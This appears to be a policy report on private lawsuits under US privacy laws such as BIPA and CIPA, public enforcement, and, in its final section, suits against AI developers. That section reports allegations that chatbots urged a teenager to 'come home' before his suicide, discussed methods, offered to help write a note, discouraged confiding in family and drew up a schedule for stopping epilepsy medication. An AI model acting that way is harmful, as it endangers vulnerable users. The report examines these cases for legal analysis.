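Anyone can look for this violation from home. Web browsers include developer tools that list every server a page contacts, the time of each request and much of the data it carries. A person can load a page and check the list for advertising or analytics companies. The list also shows whether a tracker's request went out before the visitor clicked anything on the consent banner. The check takes a few minutes, requires nothing from the defendant and can be repeated on other sites. By contrast, more than three years after the suit began, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* still lack the age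 data they need.

Under the California law, a person injured by a violation can claim $5,000 without proving a loss, and some plaintiffs counted each visit or page view as a separate violation. Even when a weak claim alleges only one violation, a company has reason to settle. If getting the claim dismissed would cost $20,000, a $5,000 settlement is cheaper. According to an analysis for a California legislative committee, quoted by Inside Class Actions (2026), businesses often settle quickly, which encourages the senders of demand letters to send more.

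### The Flo Health verdict and the split among courts

Few CIPA suits over tracking have reached a jury. One that did concerned Flo, an app for recording periods and pregnancies. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* tested what data popular apps were sending out and found that Flo sent Facebook data showing when a user was having a period or intended to get pregnant. Flo's developers had built in Facebook code that reported what users did in the app.

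Users sued Flo and the companies that received the data. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, leaving Meta, Facebook's owner, as the only defendant when a San Francisco jury reached its verdict in August 2025. The jurors found that Meta had used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record users' confidential communications without consent, in breach of section 632. Meta said it does not want health data and forbids developers to send it. At $5,000 a person, every 100,000 class members would add $500 million to the possible damages.

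The same code ran on every user's phone, so one trial could decide the question for the whole class. The information was also far more sensitive than an IP address. The case is a better example of what CIPA can do for people than the suits over ordinary web trackers, but it depended on reporters revealing what the app was sending.

Judges have disagreed about how far CIPA reaches. In the federal court where the Flo jury sat, Judge Rita Lin let a pen-register claim against Fandom, which hosts fan websites, proceed in 2024. A year later her colleague Vince Chhabria ruled against a patient whose visits to an eating disorder clinic's website had been reported to Meta. He held that section 631 applies only if Meta read the information while it was in transit, and that Meta had not. He also urged the legislature to rewrite the law, whose language he considered a mess. Judges also disagree about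 whether a software vendor is a third party listening in or a tool of the website, which may record its own conversations with visitors.

Higher courts had done little to resolve these questions, partly because companies settled before anyone could appeal. According to Goodwin, two appeals on the pen-register section were pending at the end of August 2026. In *Variety Media v. Superior Court*, a California appeals court was considering whether the section covers internet tracking at all. In *Drummer v. CoStar*, the Ninth Circuit was considering whether people have standing to sue when a tracker collects only this kind of information.

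### What SB 690 ended

The legislature acted before those courts did. The first version of the bill, SB 690, would have exempted data processing for a "commercial business purpose" from all three sections. It passed the state Senate 35–0 in June 2025 but stalled in the Assembly, where a committee found it too broad and, in July 2026, narrowed it to the pen-register section. That version passed with no votes against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30.

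Under SB 690, from January 1, 2027, only the state attorney general can bring pen register claims against private companies over their websites and apps, though the conduct remains illegal. People can still sue under sections 631 and 632, including over websites, and under the federal Wiretap Act, other states' laws and the common law. The Flo verdict rests on section 632, which SB 690 does not change.

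The bill also ends pending pen-register claims in suits filed since January 1, 2025, two years before it takes effect. Pen-register claims in earlier suits can continue. If a suit combines pen-register and wiretap claims, only the pen-register claim ends. Goodwin notes that completed settlements and final judgments stand.

Plaintiffs may challenge this retroactive effect, but the challenge looks difficult. California courts have long held that repealing a right that exists only by statute ends pending claims that depend on it, unless the legislature says otherwise. The rule resembles the Seventh Circuit's view in *Clay* that plaintiffs have no vested right to a particular remedy.

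Plaintiffs' lawyers had begun to adapt by the time Governor Newsom signed SB 690. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, describe demand letters that rely on the California law's wiretapping section and the federal Wiretap Act. Other plaintiffs accuse companies of fraud because their sites ignore the choices visitors make in cookie banners. Most of these claims have survived early motions to dismiss, and the evidence still comes from a browser. Pan and colleagues also expect wiretap claims in arbitration, where defendants have fewer ways to seek penalties for baseless filings.

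More changes to CIPA may follow. Newsom wrote in his signing message, quoted by WilmerHale, that other old provisions of the act are "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants".

California and Illinois responded to the same complaint in different ways. Illinois reduced what a suit could pay but left everyone's right to sue in place, so a worker whose employer takes a fingerprint without consent can still get up to $1,000 or $5,000. California kept its $5,000 award but ended the right to claim it for one kind of violation, so a person whose IP address goes to an advertiser now depends on the attorney general to sue.

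### What makes a right usable?

Five features help explain why plaintiffs used these two laws so often. The table compares the two laws with the accuracy rules in the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and with hiring discrimination law as it applies to software.

| Feature | BIPA | CIPA (website trackers) | FCRA (wrong entries) | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the violation? | Usually | Yes, in a browser | Often, after requesting the file | Rarely |
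| Does the law fix a sum? | Up to $1,000 or $5,000 | $5,000 | $100 to $1,000, if willful | No |
| Can people win without proving a loss? | Yes, since *Rosenbach* | Yes in state court; often not in federal court | Only if the breach was willful | No |
| Are the facts the same for everyone? | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Disputed |
| Can people avoid arbitration? | Often | Often | Often | Often |

A visible violation is not enough to bring suits. BIPA led to few suits before 2019, even though workers could see the fingerprint readers on time clocks and the act already provided for fixed sums. Suits became common once it was certain that a worker could collect without proving a loss. Still, people are much less likely to sue over a violation they cannot see. New York City received two complaints about hiring software in two years, while consumers, who can read their own credit files, sent the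 federal government millions of complaints about credit reporting in 2025. The BIPA suits against Clearview AI are an exception. The company built face templates from photos on the web without their subjects knowing, but people learned of it from the press.

FCRA is a good test of the other features because it covers very different violations. Its rule on printed card receipts had all of those features. A customer could see the expiration date on the receipt, a willful violation carried damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, and the same machine printed every customer's receipt. That helps explain the hundreds of suits that made Congress intervene. Errors in credit files differ from person to person, so consumers sue over them one at a time.

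A law can be widely used even when plaintiffs don't share identical facts. Consumers filed more than 8,000 suits under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 2025, mostly as individuals. An error in a credit report can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage, which makes the claim worth more than the fixed sum set by the law, and a company that loses pays the consumer's lawyer. Identical facts matter most when each claim is small and a lawyer needs many of them to cover the cost of suing.

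A fixed sum is not always necessary either. Workers and applicants filed more than 88,000 discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the 2024 fiscal year, although federal employment law sets no minimum payment for most of them. A person fired by a hostile manager usually knows who made the decision and can claim lost wages. An applicant rejected by software may have had only a small chance of getting the job, so the loss is hard to prove and the suit pays little. The lack of a fixed sum therefore hinders claims over hiring software more than discrimination claims in general.

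The suit against Eightfold AI looks like an attempt to give a hiring case features that such cases usually lack. The plaintiffs rely on FCRA's disclosure rules, so they do not need data that would prove bias. If they are right, the violation is the same for every applicant, and each could recover up to $1,000 if it was willful. The approach has worked in simpler cases. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let a job applicant sue because an employer had put a liability waiver in its background-check disclosure form, which is supposed to contain only the disclosure. Every applicant who received that form had the same claim. But winning on this theory would not show whether Eightfold's scores are fair.

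Arbitration explains less of the difference between these laws, because many plaintiffs under each of them have no contract with the defendant. The drivers at BNSF's gates worked for other companies. Employees who had signed arbitration agreements could still sue the maker of the time clock, as workers did with Kronos, which settled for $15.3 million. Trackers usually start before website visitors have accepted any terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause that customers could reach only through a link at the bottom of the page. Credit bureaus keep files on people who never signed up with them, and most rejected applicants have no employment contract.

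Some BIPA plaintiffs lose this advantage. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that union members generally have to bring their fingerprint claims through the grievance process in their union's contract.

### Ruinous sums for technical breaches

Businesses object that both laws make them pay enormous sums for conduct that hurts nobody. In a brief supporting White Castle, business groups including the National Association of Manufacturers (2023) warned of liability in the millions or billions of dollars. The defense firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says that plaintiffs' lawyers used the prospect of "annihilative damages" to inflate their settlement demands, especially as trial approached. A company that expects to win may still settle because it cannot risk a judgment that would bankrupt it.

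The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2026) blames Illinois court rulings for "no-injury lawsuits" and cites the state's $21.3 billion in tort costs in 2022. That figure covers injury claims of every kind, so it is weak evidence about BIPA.

In *Rosenbach*, the Illinois Supreme Court reasoned that skipping the consent step is more than a technical violation, because the act gives people control over their biometrics partly by letting them refuse. The court expected the expense of getting consent to be insignificant compared with the harm from a lost or stolen biometric, and it said the threat of suits gives companies "the strongest possible incentive to conform to the law". Plaintiffs can also argue that the ruinous awards never materialized. White Castle's $17 billion figure was the company's own estimate, BNSF paid a third of the original verdict, and judges may award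 less than the maximum.

This reply does not fully answer the point about settlements, because a company negotiating before trial has to consider the largest possible award even if a judge would probably reduce it. Damages for every scan also had no sensible relation to the harm. A worker who scanned in twice a day could claim about $500,000 for one year of negligent violations, and one who had worked there longer could claim more, although each had lost control of one fingerprint. Illinois's amendment fixed this without taking away anyone's right to sue.

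The plaintiffs' case is weakest for pen registers. Websites need visitors' IP addresses to work, and many of the people who sued had visited the sites to look for violations. Yet the law offered them $5,000 each. An older applicant whom biased software rejects a hundred times has no fixed sum to claim, and must first prove a pattern that only the software's users can see.

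## Does private litigation change what companies do?

Lawsuits under BIPA and CIPA have cost companies a great deal of money, but the awards don't show whether companies stopped scanning faces or sharing browsing data. A lawsuit caused a change only if the company wouldn't have made it anyway, and companies rarely explain such decisions candidly. The best-documented cases are Facebook and Clearview AI, which both faced BIPA suits over face recognition and later cut back its use.

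### Facebook closes its face-recognition system

The software at issue in the Illinois class action scanned uploaded photos and suggested whom to tag. Facebook faced pressure from several sources before it shut the system down.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Illinois users sue under BIPA |
| July 2019 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders Facebook to delete some face data and get express consent in future |
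| August 2019 | The Ninth Circuit lets the Illinois class action go ahead |
| September 2019 | Facebook starts leaving face recognition off for people who ignore its notice about the setting |
| February 2021 | Judge James Donato approves the $650 million settlement |
| November 2021 | Facebook announces that it will close the system |

Judge Donato had rejected the first version of the settlement, partly because its terms on conduct did not seem to require meaningful change. Facebook then agreed to turn off face recognition for everyone who had not opted in, and to delete class members' face templates unless they gave express consent (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, 2021). A product manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide, so a suit by Illinois users affected people everywhere.

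But Facebook had already moved in that direction. In September, Facebook (2019) announced a global change, weeks after both the FTC's order and the Ninth Circuit's ruling, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more. The FTC's order did not force the later closure because, as EPIC points out, it let the company keep using the technology.

The settlement did not require the closure either. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and the company could have gone on recognizing them, but it said it would delete more than a billion templates. Jerome Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, attributed the decision to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention lawsuits. That omission means little, because a company has no reason to encourage plaintiffs' lawyers. Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook is ending its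 controversial face recognition system*, reported for the Associated Press that Facebook was also dealing with a scandal over internal documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, when it made the announcement.

If Facebook had kept its face recognition system, it would have had to defend the validity of every Illinois user's consent against further BIPA claims. The suit therefore gave Facebook a good reason to shut the system down, but no public evidence shows that this reason was decisive.

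### Clearview gives up its private customers

The evidence that litigation changed a company's behavior is much stronger for Clearview, which linked its decision to stop serving private companies to a lawsuit in a court filing. The *New York Times* exposed its face-search business in January 2020, and David Mutnick sued under BIPA that month. Clearview had provided its tool to more than 2,200 police departments, agencies and companies, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition To Private Companies*. Bank of America employees had run more than 1,900 searches.

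In May 2020 Mutnick asked a judge for an injunction to stop Clearview from using Illinois residents' data. Clearview replied that an injunction was unnecessary because it was canceling every account in Illinois, along with every account not linked to a government body. Lawmakers and social media companies were also pressing Clearview, but that pressure does not easily explain why it dropped police departments in Illinois in particular.

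Clearview could have gone back on this promise once the threat of an injunction had passed. That same month the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in an Illinois court, together with groups that represent survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers. The settlement they reached in May 2022 made the promise binding. According to the ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, Clearview agreed to these terms:

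- It may never give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, apart from narrow exceptions in BIPA.
- For five years it may not give access to any Illinois police force, other state or local body, or private entity.
- Illinois residents can opt out of appearing in search results, and Clearview will spend $50,000 on advertising this option.
- It will no longer give individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

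The ACLU calls the terms it won from Clearview a big victory, and they did end one of the company's lines of business nationwide, which no BIPA damages award has done. But they left Clearview free to sell to police outside Illinois and to keep collecting faceprints. It had more than 10 billion at the time and said it was on track for 100 billion. Illinois residents must upload a photo of themselves to the company to opt out, and the ban on Illinois police access expires in 2027.

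### A class settlement paid in shares

Other plaintiffs brought class actions for money, and a federal court in Chicago combined them. Clearview had little to pay them with. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* cites a memo in the case stating that the company's investor funding and government contracts had dried up during the litigation. Judge David Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, recounts the mediator's view that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

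Clearview and the class agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the deal's approval. The class valued the stake at about $52 million. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal, so the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did.

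Two class members objected, with help from the advocacy group Public Citizen. They argued that the deal made people's compensation depend on the growth of the business they had sued to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan coalition of states supported them and asked for an injunction or at least a nationwide opt-out.

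On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of the deal, but for a different reason. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the class members who would get one share of the fund, while each Illinois member would get ten and each member from California, New York or Virginia five. Hamilton wrote that a court could approve a deal paid in equity and without an injunction. The ACLU settlement had already weakened the class's best claim for an injunction, and a trial might have used up Clearview's assets before anyone was paid. More than six years after the first suits, the class had received nothing.

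Some of Clearview's later changes had little to do with private suits. The company extended its opt-out to California and Virginia to comply with their newer privacy laws, Hamilton notes, although residents generally cannot sue over breaches of those laws.

### Have other companies started to comply?

No published study appears to compare employers' or shops' consent practices before and after the wave of BIPA suits. The number of suits is a poor measure of whether those practices changed, because people had five years to file. A suit filed in 2023 may concern time-clock consent practices that the employer corrected in 2019.

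Some companies avoid the risk of lawsuits by withholding products or features. Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience* reports that some restrict features in certain states, partly because of statutory damages. Sony does not sell its face-recognizing robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois. This protects people who would have refused a scan, but it also denies the product to customers who would have agreed to one. Analysis Group is a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses for litigation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

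The closest thing to before-and-after data is on hospital websites' tracking pixels, which send data about visitors' activity to companies such as Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuits, HHS Pressure Drive Drop in Pixel Use on Health Sites* (2025) reports that more than 98% of US hospitals used them in 2021. A health-care marketing firm, Hedy & Hopp, found them on 55% of the provider websites it checked in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

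Both patients and regulators had put pressure on hospitals over tracking pixels. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, settled a class action for $18 million in 2022, and by 2023 there were hundreds of similar federal suits. In December 2022 the federal health department warned that some tracking broke HIPAA. A federal judge struck down part of this guidance in June 2024, yet pixel use kept falling. The ruling did not affect private suits, so the continued fall is some evidence that hospitals were responding to them. Andrew Coffman, a health-care litigator, told Bloomberg Law that most hospitals get these cases dismissed, but the rest may face settlement demands of a few million dollars.

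The size of the drop is uncertain because the 98% figure comes from a different study with a different sample. Publicity also had a separate effect. After the news site The Markup investigated in 2022, 28 hospitals removed Meta's pixel or stopped it from sending patient information, according to the site's *Pixel Hunt*.

The largest companies seem to have changed less. The Next Web's *Hospital websites are still leaking patient data to advertisers* describes a 2026 investigation that found trackers on the pages where patients register or log in at nine of the ten biggest listed US health insurance, hospital and laboratory companies. A settlement of a few million dollars is a small expense for companies of that size.

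Many websites keep the settings that come with a tracker. *PixelConfig* (Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) used archived web pages to reconstruct how 18,000 health websites had set up Meta's pixel between 2017 and 2024. Up to 98.4% of the sites used features that Meta switched on by default, such as recording button clicks. At most 34.3% used Meta's strictest limit on data sharing, mostly because Meta had turned it on. The study doesn't measure the effect of lawsuits, but it suggests that a suit that changed Meta's defaults could affect far more patients than suits against one hospital at a time.

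Compliance can also be very poor where individuals have no general right to sue. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined the 522 data brokers registered in California, companies that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Only 9% fully met their duty to publish figures on the privacy requests they receive. In a sample of 250 brokers, 43% made it impossible for people to exercise all their rights, and 72% broke the state's privacy act in at least one way. Employers' response to New York City's Local Law 144 was similar, but neither study includes a comparison group of companies that individuals could sue. The millions of complaints about credit reporting, where individuals can sue, suggest that a private right doesn't guarantee compliance either.

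All these studies measure what outsiders can see. *Privacy Law's Reality Check* (Corren, 2026), a review of the empirical research, concludes that privacy laws fall short in practice and that researchers pay too little attention to companies' hidden uses of data. For example, a hospital can remove a tracking pixel and send the same data to an advertiser from its own servers, where a visitor's browser can't detect it.

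### The dispute over private enforcement

In *Enforcing Privacy Law*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) told Vermont legislators that a privacy law that doesn't allow private suits is fatally flawed. He argued first that agencies lack capacity. The FTC brought 101 internet privacy cases between 2009 and 2019, about ten a year. It had 61 staff working on privacy in 2020, while Ireland's regulator had 150 employees in 2023.

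Solove's other main argument is that agencies lack independence. When the FTC tried to restrict advertising to children in the 1970s, Congress cut its funding and took away its most efficient way of making rules. Lauren Henry Scholz's 2022 article relies on the same two weaknesses of agencies. Both are academics, but Solove also owns a company that sells privacy training, which businesses would probably buy more of if enforcement were stricter.

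The best-known opponent of private suits is the Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. IAPP quotes a Chamber paper that calls such suits "poor tools for addressing privacy issues". In April 2024, while Vermont legislators were considering a privacy bill with a private right of action, a life insurers' group gave them the Institute's *A Bad Match* (2021), a paper against BIPA suits. The governor vetoed the bill that June.

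Goldberg and Hansen make a similar case about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, an October 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to moderate Democrats. Goldberg is a partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies. They argue that people injured by AI can already sue under consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law, and that a new private right would mainly reward lawyers for finding technical breaches. Their strongest point is that an investigator who finds that a developer was not at fault can give it time to fix the system, while a lawyer paid from the award has little reason to accept a fix without money.

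Their claim that existing law is enough is weaker. They cite *Mobley v. Workday* as an example of its use, but the plaintiffs in that case still lack the age data they need. They also write that the Supreme Court held that *Spokeo* should be dismissed, but Robins later established standing.

The claim that lawyers keep most of the benefit often depends on comparing a firm's fee with one claimant's payment, which is misleading because the fee covers work for a whole class. *Who Benefits from BIPA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found an average of $11.5 million per law firm per case across eight consumer settlements, compared with $506 per claimant. In the Facebook case, for example, the lawyers received only 15% of the fund.

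The same study found that 88% of BIPA suits were about workplace time clocks, which supports the complaint that suits cluster around a few kinds of conduct. Solove calls claims of out-of-control litigation overblown, but California's pen-register suits are hard to reconcile with his view. Private suits can be excessive under one section of a law while most violations of other sections go unpunished, so evidence of one problem does not disprove the other.

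### What public enforcement achieves

Texas has the strongest example in favor of public enforcement. Its biometric law, like BIPA, requires consent, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state sued Meta in February 2022 over Facebook's face recognition and settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024. That was more than twice what the Illinois class won, in less than half the time. The attorney general did not have to meet the requirements for a class action or overcome the terms of users' contracts.

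Texas also has more people, so its settlement comes to about $45 per resident, compared with about $51 in Illinois. The money went to the state, and Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned received none of it. It is hard to credit Texas with changing Meta's conduct, because no Texas attorney general had used the law in court before and the suit came three months after Facebook announced the closure. The Illinois class action had already shown that such claims could succeed.

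European regulators got Facebook to delete its European face-recognition data while the technology was still new, two years before anyone in Illinois sued. Irish and German officials had confirmed the deletion by 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Facebook mulls facial recognition for profile pictures*.

American agencies have also stopped harmful practices directly. General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, which turned it into risk scores for insurers. Some drivers paid more for insurance or could not get it, and most drivers would have struggled to trace a higher premium to data from their car. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that GM's settlement with the FTC bars it from selling individual customers' data for five years.

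Such cases are rare, however. California's attorney general once expected to bring no more than three cases a year under the state's privacy act, according to the IAPP, and Solove says some state attorneys general have brought no privacy cases. Even a large penalty can be small for a big company. Ormerod points out that the FTC's record $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 amounted to about a month of the company's earnings. Public enforcement can therefore work very well in the cases an agency chooses, but a company that breaks the law has a good chance of not being pursued.

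### Private suits on the state's behalf

Ormerod proposes qui tam suits as a compromise. In these suits, a private person, known as a relator, sues on behalf of the government and keeps part of the award. English courts heard such suits in the thirteenth century, and the first US Congress passed several qui tam laws. The best-known American example today is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government.

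Suppose again that a company owes $10 million for violating the rights of 10,000 people. Under a qui tam law that gives the relator 25%, $2.5 million would go to the relator and $7.5 million to the state. Because the claim belongs to the state, an arbitration clause in a customer's contract need not block it, and the relator does not have to represent a class. The Supreme Court has held that relators have standing to sue over the government's injury. Ormerod argues that privacy suits fit this model because mass surveillance harms society as well as individuals.

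Qui tam could also help with hidden harms, because the relator could be an employee. An engineer who has seen a hiring model mark down older applicants has evidence that no rejected applicant can get. But the 10,000 people would receive nothing unless the law reserved part of the award for them. The proposal would also strengthen Goldberg and Hansen's objection, since the person who profits need not have been harmed.

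The legal advantages depend on careful drafting. California lets employees sue over labor violations on the state's behalf, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that employers can send an employee's own part of such a case to arbitration. Ormerod wants a privacy law to avoid that weakness by keeping the relator's role separate from any personal claim. A federal version also faces a constitutional risk, because in 2024 a federal judge in Florida struck down the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions. The judge held that relators exercise executive power without a proper appointment, and the government appealed.

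### Correction and deletion without damages

Legislators could let people sue only to have their data corrected or deleted. IAPP suggests choosing which duties individuals can enforce, or letting them seek only court orders. Its model is the part of the Americans with Disabilities Act that covers shops and hotels, under which private plaintiffs can get barriers removed but cannot claim damages.

That model discourages lawsuits less than it might seem to, because the losing business usually pays the plaintiff's lawyer. Goldberg and Hansen describe one person who filed more than 600 suits under the disability law in five years, over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. Without fee-shifting there would be too few suits, since few people would pay a lawyer to get one record deleted.

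Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the California brokers that published figures received a median of 7,037 deletion requests, compared with 10 requests to know what data the broker had collected. California residents can now seek deletion without a lawsuit by using a public website to send a single request that goes to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests every 45 days. People no longer have to work out which brokers hold their data, but deletion cannot compensate anyone who has already lost a job or an apartment.

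### Compensation under European law

Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for financial or other damage caused by a violation of the regulation. The company has to pay unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. This moves some of the burden of proof to the company, which holds the records.

In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on when people can claim money for a breach of data protection law. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm and social and demographic data to predict which political parties people favored. One man, who had not consented, was upset by the prediction about him and claimed €1,000. The court held that he had to prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. This makes the test easier to meet than the American one, which requires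 a harm similar to those courts have traditionally recognized.

The sums are usually small because European courts award compensation, not punitive damages. In January 2025 an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because a login link on one of its websites had sent his IP address to Meta. The court applied a law for EU institutions that parallels the GDPR. California's pen-register section set damages of $5,000 for similar conduct. An award of €400 will not cover a lawyer's fees, and in some countries a losing plaintiff also owes the other side's costs, so Article 82 claims over minor harms depend on collective actions. Since 2023 EU countries have had to let approved consumer groups bring them.

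## Can people harmed by frontier AI sue its developers?

People harmed by frontier AI can sue its developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few American statutes deal with injuries from these models, so plaintiffs rely mostly on tort law and general bans on deceptive business practices, which are much older than AI. The best-known suits concern people who died or became seriously ill after long conversations with a chatbot. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits in July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

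### Negligence, defective products and deception

A negligence claim is mainly a dispute about the company's conduct, such as which tests it ran before release and what it did when its monitoring detected a user in danger.

A strict product liability claim can succeed even against a careful company, because a seller has to pay when a defective product injures someone. A product can be defective because of its design or because it was sold without an adequate warning. California juries may find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design, which helps people who cannot see how a system works.

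Product liability law applies only to products, and a chatbot also looks like a service because it runs on the company's computers and writes something different for each user. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Consumer protection law bans misleading claims about what a company sells, but it is more useful to a state attorney general than to a bereaved family. California's unfair competition law, for example, lets individuals sue only if they lost money or property, and they can recover what the company took from them but not compensation for an injury. Someone who used a free chatbot would get little or nothing.

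### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months using Character.AI, an app in which a language model plays fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the characters drew him into sexual role play, and that one based on a *Game of Thrones* heroine urged him to "come home" to her shortly before he killed himself in February 2024. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, which had rehired them.

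The company argued that the First Amendment bars claims over words. Courts had often accepted this defense for older media. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss Garcia's suit on this ground, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News.

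The judge said she was not prepared to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it can never be speech. The Free Speech Center reports that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

Conway also let the product liability claims proceed, but only for defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not for the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. The missing age check is clearly a design decision. The message asking Sewell to come home is expression, but a lawyer could attribute the harm to a design that allows romantic role play with a child.

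Judge Conway allowed the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices to proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Google also remained a defendant because of its alleged part in developing the technology.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. A defendant usually cannot appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the parties settled in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court closed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. The ruling is therefore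 one trial judge's view, which other courts are free to reject.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations afterward and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but never ended a conversation. They note in the complaint that OpenAI uses similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

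OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

Plaintiffs in seven other suits asked a California court to put their cases and *Raine* under one judge. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 suits and paused them until the courts had assigned a judge to run them, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The pause also blocked motions over evidence. Combining the cases lets families share the cost of experts, but a family whose case is ready sooner has to wait for the others.

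Five of the eight suits in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three plaintiffs say ChatGPT fed delusions or caused other psychological harm. Four suits also use negligence per se, a rule that lets a plaintiff prove carelessness by showing the defendant broke a safety law. The lawyers' motion cites the crimes of assisting a suicide and involuntary manslaughter.

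In July 2026 the judge was still working out how *Raine* and the other coordinated suits should proceed, and none had reached a jury. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Other plaintiffs have brought different claims. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A proposed class action, also from October, accuses OpenAI of taking children's data.

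### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. The eight coordinated their suits and hired the same outside lawyers, and many passages in the complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

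The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe while knowing that they could encourage suicide, violence and delusions or give dangerous medical advice. They cite as evidence its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it chose for its app. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. Montana relies partly on its own privacy law, and Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

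A state can avoid most of the difficulties a family faces. Its case is about what OpenAI told the public, so it doesn't have to prove that one conversation caused one death. It has accepted no terms of service, and it can usually demand documents before filing. But any penalties will go to the states unless a court or settlement sets aside money for victims. Each state can also end its suit without the families' agreement.

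### Injury, cause and evidence

Lack of standing defeated many privacy suits, but it is not an obstacle here because a death is a concrete injury in any court. Most of the families are in state court anyway. The harm is also visible, and relatives who can open the person's phone or account may find the whole conversation, while a rejected job applicant has no comparable evidence.

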